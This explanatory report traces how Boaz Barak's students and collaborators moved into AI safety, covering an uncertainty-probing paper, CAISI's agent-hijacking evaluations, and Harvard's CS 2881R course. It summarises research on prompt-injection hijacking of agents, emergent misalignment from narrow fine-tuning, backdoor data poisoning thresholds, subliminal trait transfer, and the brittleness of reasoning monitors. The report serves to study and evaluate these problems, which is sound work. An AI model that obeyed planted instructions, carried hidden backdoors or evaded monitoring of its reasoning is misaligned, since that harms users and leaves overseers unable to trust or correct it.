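A language model can be uncertain about the next word for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing a fact, as when a model is uncertain how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has only one right continuation. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the text itself, as with "Vänern is", which has many good continuations that no amount of training would narrow to one.

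In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's internal activity reveals if it is uncertain about the next word because it lacks knowledge or because the text is inherently unpredictable. Gustaf Ahdritz is one of Barak's advisees, and Barak, Edelman and Vyas are coauthors. They hoped to address hallucination, since a model that picks a word without knowing the relevant fact is often making something up. A detector could highlight such words or make the model try again.

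Nobody knows the true probabilities of ordinary text, so the researchers let a larger model stand in for them. They measured its uncertainty by its entropy,

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the probability it gives to token t. H is close to zero when nearly all the probability falls on one token. The main experiment went as follows:

1. Take Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ends, and find tokens where a small model, LLaMA 7B, is moderately unsure. Its entropy there is between 2 and 3 bits, about the uncertainty of choosing among four to eight equally likely words.
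2. Give the same text to a model several times larger. If the large model is almost certain, label the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the large model is about as unsure as the small one, label it aleatoric.
3. Train a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the small model's internal activations, to predict the label without consulting the large model.

The small model's uncertainty is about the same in both groups, so the probe cannot succeed just by detecting that uncertainty. The researchers also balanced the groups by the preceding token.

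They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random epistemic case above a random aleatoric one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored 0.94 with a 30-billion-parameter model as the reference and 0.93 with a 65-billion one, while a simple cutoff on the small model's entropy scored 0.54. Probes trained only on Wikipedia still scored about 0.8 on computer code.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the test left out the cases in between. With those included, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from about 85% to about 75%. The researchers also tried a method that needs no larger model. They gave the small model one of its own guesses as a hint and checked whether it repeated the guess, on the theory that a model is more likely to do so when it lacks a fact. This method had an AUC of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B but was close to chance for the Pythia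 models.

The authors acknowledge that the larger model has gaps in its knowledge too. If both models lack an obscure fact, the procedure labels the small model's uncertainty aleatoric, as if there were no right answer. Invented answers about obscure facts are the hardest for readers to catch, so I would treat the result as good evidence that models contain some signal about gaps in their own knowledge, but only as a first step toward a hallucination detector.

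### Edelman's move into government

In April 2024 Edelman appeared as one of 14 major contributors to a project that was about safety from the start. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 problems and more than 200 research questions, each about the size of a dissertation. Its main audience is researchers new to the area. Barak is not an author, and the first and last authors were both at the University of Cambridge.

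Some of the survey's problems, such as how abilities change as models grow, continue Edelman's theoretical work. Others are closer to his next job. For example, a language model has no robust way to rank its developer's instructions above other text in its input, which leaves it open to manipulation.

He then took a fellowship with TechCongress, which places technologists in government. Kakade, in *Sham M. Kakade Group*, lists him among former students and interns as a "TechCongress AI Safety Fellow". According to his NIST profile, *Benjamin Edelman (Fed)* (2024), he is now Agent Security Lead at CAISI, the government body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, last updated the profile in December 2025. His team tracks how vulnerable AI systems are to attack and promotes their secure development and use, according to TechCongress's *Ben Edelman*.

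In January 2025 the institute, now called CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The work was meant to improve tests of whether an attacker can take over an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user, by planting instructions in material the agent reads. In tests on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The strongest new attack, which the institute and its British counterpart developed specifically for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. The model is now two years old, so the 81% figure is no guide to current systems, but a fixed set of known attacks can still make a system look much safer than it is.

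Edelman's role in this evaluation, if any, is undocumented. His staff profile predates the evaluation by two months, and the subject matches his current job, but the only listed author is "Technical Staff".

Working with Barak may have turned Edelman toward safety, but the order of events fits equally well if Edelman was already interested and found a willing coauthor in Barak. By the time Edelman joined the government, he had also worked with Kakade and with the large team behind the survey.

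### Shavit and the verification of training runs

The case for Barak's influence on Shavit is weaker still. Shavit wrote *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) alone while he was a doctoral student at Harvard. The paper examines how governments could monitor computing hardware to enforce rules on large AI training runs and check one another's compliance. Its subject resembles Barak's earlier work on verifying nuclear warheads, but that does not show that Barak influenced him. Shavit had already spent 2021–22 working on AI policy at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization, according to SNF Paideia's *Fire PIT Chat with Yo Shavit, Frontier AI Safety Policy Lead, OpenAI*.

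At OpenAI, Shavit helped write the updated Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models. In *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)*, a biography for the research training program MATS, he says he has also led OpenAI's dealings with CAISI, where Edelman works.

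## How the Harvard AI safety course trains students

Edelman and Shavit both reached AI safety without a Harvard course on the subject. Harvard's first AI safety course, CS 2881R, began in autumn 2025. It grew out of *CS229br Foundations of Deep Learning*, a seminar on the theory of deep learning that Barak taught at Harvard alongside a sister seminar at MIT. In 2023 his deep learning course included the three-hour lecture that became *Thoughts on AI safety*. In *Call for suggestions* (2025), he asked LessWrong readers what a whole course on AI safety should contain. He expected to keep roughly the old format, but he wanted to cover everything from malfunctions to arms races and to borrow from aviation safety, drug safety and nuclear arms control.

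Barak's announcement for students, *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), gave the course two themes. One was measurement, because AI developers tend to improve whatever they can measure, and failures such as cheating are hard even to define. The other was scale, with students asking whether each danger and each safeguard would get better or worse as AI systems grow.

Barak chose his four teaching fellows from people connected to the Machine Learning Foundations group. Two of them, Hanlin Zhang and Sunny Qin, had already worked on the group's papers about watermarks and about knowledge in language models. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching fellow, collected project ideas from other researchers and advised most of the student teams.

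### Homework Zero

To get into the course, students had to reproduce a case of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. This assignment, Homework Zero, was due a month before the first lecture. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They trained language models on insecure code, and the models' answers began to include claims that AI should enslave humans. The students followed later work by Turner and colleagues, who produced the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters using other harmful data, such as risky financial advice.

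Small models made this feasible as homework, and so did LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune. It freezes the original network and trains only a small addition to it. Where the network would multiply by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, LoRA uses

W + BA

B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and the rank, r, is small. If m and n are both 1,000 and r is 1, training adjusts 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Turner and colleagues found that rank 1 was enough to misalign a model. Barak reimbursed applicants for up to $40 of computing.

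Barak capped the class to keep discussion workable and computing costs down. After 274 people filled in an interest form, the staff chose among applicants based on their homework score, interest and background. Harvard's official evaluation later went to 65 students, while the staff sent their questionnaire to 69 people. The official figure is the safer estimate of enrollment. The other four people may have been auditors or students who dropped the course, but the staff did not explain the difference.

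This selection matters for judging Barak's influence, because everyone admitted had spent part of the summer on an AI safety experiment before the course began. Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang (2025) began their public notes on the first lecture with their reasons for enrolling. Chooi was already helping to run Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, and Siwek had read a book on alignment over the summer. Wang, a pure mathematics student at MIT, had become interested after seeing AI's progress on competition problems. Chooi also mentioned liking two of Barak's essays, *Six Thoughts* and "Machines of Faithful Obedience". So the blog helped bring at least one student to the course, though Chooi was already involved in AI safety.

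### An experiment every week

The class met once a week for two hours and 45 minutes. Students commented on the readings online beforehand, and in most weeks a few of them presented a small experiment related to the lecture. The first week's readings contrasted the view that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and become superhuman within about five years.

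Valerio Pepe presented the first experiment, which reversed Homework Zero. It tested whether training on good examples in one area could make a model better everywhere, just as training on bad examples might make it worse. Pepe started with 50 questions on bioethics and expanded them through two rounds of variations to 6,000. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, was instructed to apply four standard principles of bioethics when answering them. Pepe then fine-tuned the same model on those answers, without the instructions, and tested it on environmental policy. Two further runs used training data unrelated to ethics.

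| Training data | Alignment score, before and after | Coherence score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own bioethics answers | 77.6 → 82.4 | 81.8 → 84.9 |
| The model's own answers to ordinary prompts | 76.6 → 87.9 | 86.7 → 92.3 |
| Answers by people and other models to ordinary prompts | 76.6 → 79.9 | 86.7 → 75.4 |

Training the model on its own answers to ordinary prompts raised its alignment score by 11 points, more than twice the gain from bioethics. The improvement in the first run, which seemed to show ethics training in one area carrying over to another, may therefore have come from training the model on its own output, whatever the subject. The runs aren't strictly comparable, since the first used environmental questions and a copy of the small model as judge, while the other two used the questions from Betley and colleagues with GPT-4o as judge. Fine-tuning the model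 on ordinary answers and then asking it about environmental policy would settle the question.

The students' presentations, which earned no credit, are a fair sample of what they could do in a short time, and Barak was pleased with them. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), a progress report on LessWrong, he wrote that hearing about dead ends may be more useful to researchers than seeing only finished work.

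Students also published their notes and experiments, mostly to a small audience. On *CS 2881r* (2025), LessWrong's page for the course, their posts scored between 1 and 15 points, compared with 109 for Barak's progress report.

### Replications and final projects

For the midterm project, students picked one of five safety papers, recreated a result and varied the experiment, for example by trying it on a different model. For the final project, they produced a poster and a 5-to-10-page paper in the style of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Most students worked in groups of two to four, with about $500 per group for expenses. They could extend a replication or try something more open-ended. Those who chose an open-ended project also had to explain how it might make AI safer.

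Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) lists 19 final projects. One is "Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning", by Wirattawut Boonbandansook, Chooi, Tzeh Yuan Neoh and Wang. Subliminal learning can occur when developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. If a teacher with a preference for owls writes only lists of numbers, a student trained on those lists can acquire the same preference. This is a safety problem because developers often train models on other models' output, and they could not screen out a harmful trait by reading the data and removing anything suspicious.

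The group wanted to know how the trait gets across. They studied it in two settings:

1. In the first they only prompted the model. Some numbers are "entangled" with an animal, meaning that making one more likely in the model's output also makes the other more likely, so mentioning the right number can push the model toward owls without any training. The group found that this depended heavily on how the number was written.
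2. In the second they reproduced the effect by fine-tuning with LoRA and looked for the part of the network responsible. They traced it to early MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately, near the start of its computation.

They concluded that subliminal learning is fragile and depends on how a particular model represents its inputs, which makes it less alarming as a way for traits to spread unnoticed. But activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, did not straightforwardly prevent the effect, so developers can't count on it as an easy fix.

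Another group measured how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They fine-tuned 175 copies of Llama 3.1 8B at 16 different levels of poisoning. The backdoor worked half the time when 3.6% of the training data was poisoned, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.33% to 3.82%. Near that threshold, identical data produced a backdoor in some runs but not others, so if a developer tests one trained copy and finds no backdoor, the next copy could still have one.

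These projects are clearly safety research, and a good result for a first course. It is harder to tell how much of the work began in the course. Chooi and Wang, two of the subliminal learning paper's four authors, also wrote the first week's notes, and Chooi joined as an organizer. "House, G.P.T.", a project on detecting when a model's written reasoning is misleading, has eight authors, twice the usual maximum. This suggests that the collaboration extended beyond the class, so the course would deserve only part of the credit if the project went on to a conference.

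### What students said about their plans

Harvard's official evaluation (2025) received responses from 44 of the 65 students (68%). The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, above the department mean of 3.99. Students rated the feedback on their work 3.59, below the department mean of 3.68. They complained that project instructions came late and that course materials were scattered across several websites. One wrote that Barak seemed "checked-out" from about halfway through the semester and that a teaching fellow did most of the work, though 21 of the 29 students who rated him called him excellent.

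Several students wanted more technical depth. The official prerequisites included proofs, probability and information theory, yet one student reported that the course "doesn't use any real math". Barak may draw theorists into safety, but mathematically trained students in CS 2881R spent their time mainly on experiments and discussion, and little on proofs.

Harvard also asked students whether the course had affected their plans for study or work. Of the 32 who answered, nine chose "very much so", nine "quite a bit", eight "moderately", five "somewhat" and one "not at all". Harvard did not ask in which direction students' plans had changed, and half the class did not answer. In written comments, one student now considered AI safety the world's most important problem and wanted to work on it soon. Another said the course had strengthened an existing wish to do so, and a third had enjoyed the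 course but kept the same research interests.

Harvard compiled these answers on December 24, 2025, two weeks after the poster session. Nobody seems to have followed up with the class since, so it is unknown how many students acted on their plans.

### Teaching safety while working at OpenAI

Barak works on alignment at OpenAI while teaching students how to judge the safety of its products. He disclosed this in the 2025 syllabus for Harvard's *CS 2881R*, under the heading "potential conflict of interest". Students concerned about this could go to him, the other staff or the administration of Harvard's engineering school. The course would discuss models from several companies, and he added that he would consider it a great success if graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

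That addresses the suspicion that he is recruiting for his employer, but it does less to address the possibility that a course taught from inside the industry will be too uncritical of the industry as a whole. One student wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and left little time to question speakers. The same student thought that recording nearly every class for YouTube discouraged controversy. The recordings also made the course useful to outsiders, so Barak could not easily have fixed this without losing some of that benefit. Of the 29 students who answered, however, 27 agreed that they were comfortable expressing views on controversial topics.

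Barak raised the problem himself in his progress report. He admitted that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI, that he knew its methods best, and that he wasn't sure how well he was handling the conflict. A reader replied that other AI safety programs had attracted speakers from across the field and suggested sending cold emails. Barak replied on LessWrong with a list of seven confirmed guests from elsewhere and said he wanted lectures that fitted together rather than a series of "canned talks".

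Adding the OpenAI guests in the syllabus to his list gives eleven people. Four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic, one at Google DeepMind, and three at the independent research organizations METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The spread of employers is reasonable, but eight of the eleven worked for companies competing to build more capable AI. Students may not have heard anyone argue that these companies should stop.

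Some of the students' projects were more skeptical of industry research. One group tested Anthropic's finding that models can detect and name concepts that researchers inject into their internal activity. The group reproduced the result in a small open model, with 20% accuracy, but it broke down when they changed the prompt. Another group reported inconsistencies in "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that researchers propose using to control its character. A third argued that monitoring a model's written reasoning, a method that OpenAI guest Bowen Baker has worked on, is "fundamentally brittle".

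In the most serious version of the complaint, a LessWrong reader pointed out after the first year that OpenAI says it wants to develop systems capable of recursive self-improvement. The reader considered this about as dangerous as building mirror life (synthetic bacteria made of mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognize), and worried that courses like Barak's would dismiss such concerns and focus on short-term harms that embarrass companies. Another reader thought a connection to OpenAI was acceptable as long as the instructor tells students that many reasonable people find the AI companies' conduct highly irresponsible, but was more concerned that people who take the danger most seriously rarely get university posts that would let them teach such a course.

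Barak gave a full lecture on AI self-improvement in October 2025, and Joshua Qin's posted notes (2025) place it at the core of the debate over how fast AI could take off. The central question was whether AI that helps with AI research makes each advance come sooner, or whether new ideas become harder to find faster than the AI improves. The assigned readings included Tom Davidson's work on an "intelligence explosion", and the optional ones included a case against it. Nearly all the readings were about whether self-improvement would happen and how quickly, rather than whether a company should attempt it.

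### The second year

Barak brought the course back in autumn 2026 with a different mix of guests, and several of the changes bear on these complaints.

| Topic | Guests in 2025 | Guests in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and hacking | Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr, Anthropic | Nicholas Carlini |
| Recursive self-improvement | None listed | Dwarkesh Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo |
| Economics of AI | Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist | Erik Brynjolfsson, Chad Jones |
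| Reward hacking | Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research; Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | John Schulman |

The most significant addition is Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, in which recursive self-improvement can end in human extinction. The course has him lecture on this danger, which suggests that it takes the danger seriously. He appeared with Patel, a podcaster known for long interviews with AI researchers. Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, also left the company in 2024.

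The course's topics have changed as AI has developed. In 2025 Carlini's lecture was mostly about attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. In 2026 he lectured on AI systems' ability to hack. Barak's lecture on training language models now also covers inference, which means running a model after it is trained.

The students who wrote up the first six lectures included sophomores, juniors and two students pursuing a joint engineering and business degree. One sophomore was already researching jailbreaks, so the course still attracts people who have begun safety work elsewhere. Barak now publishes the students' notes on Windows on Theory, where the blog's longtime readership of theorists can find them.

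### Use at other universities

Soon after the course began, a reader added its public curriculum to the self-study list on AISafety.com. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) later invited faculty and graduate students elsewhere to apply for help running a version of the course. No university seems to have announced such a version so far.

The clearest academic use of Barak's lecture notes is in a graduate course that the mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich taught in Toronto in autumn 2026. The outline, Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), lists them with notes from two similar courses, by Roger Grosse at Toronto and Lionel Levine at Cornell. Liokumovich's course has much more theory than Barak's, with weeks on learning theory, game theory and formal guarantees, so Barak's notes can have supplied only part of it. But its students are closer than Barak's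 own to the people he has been writing for on his blog.
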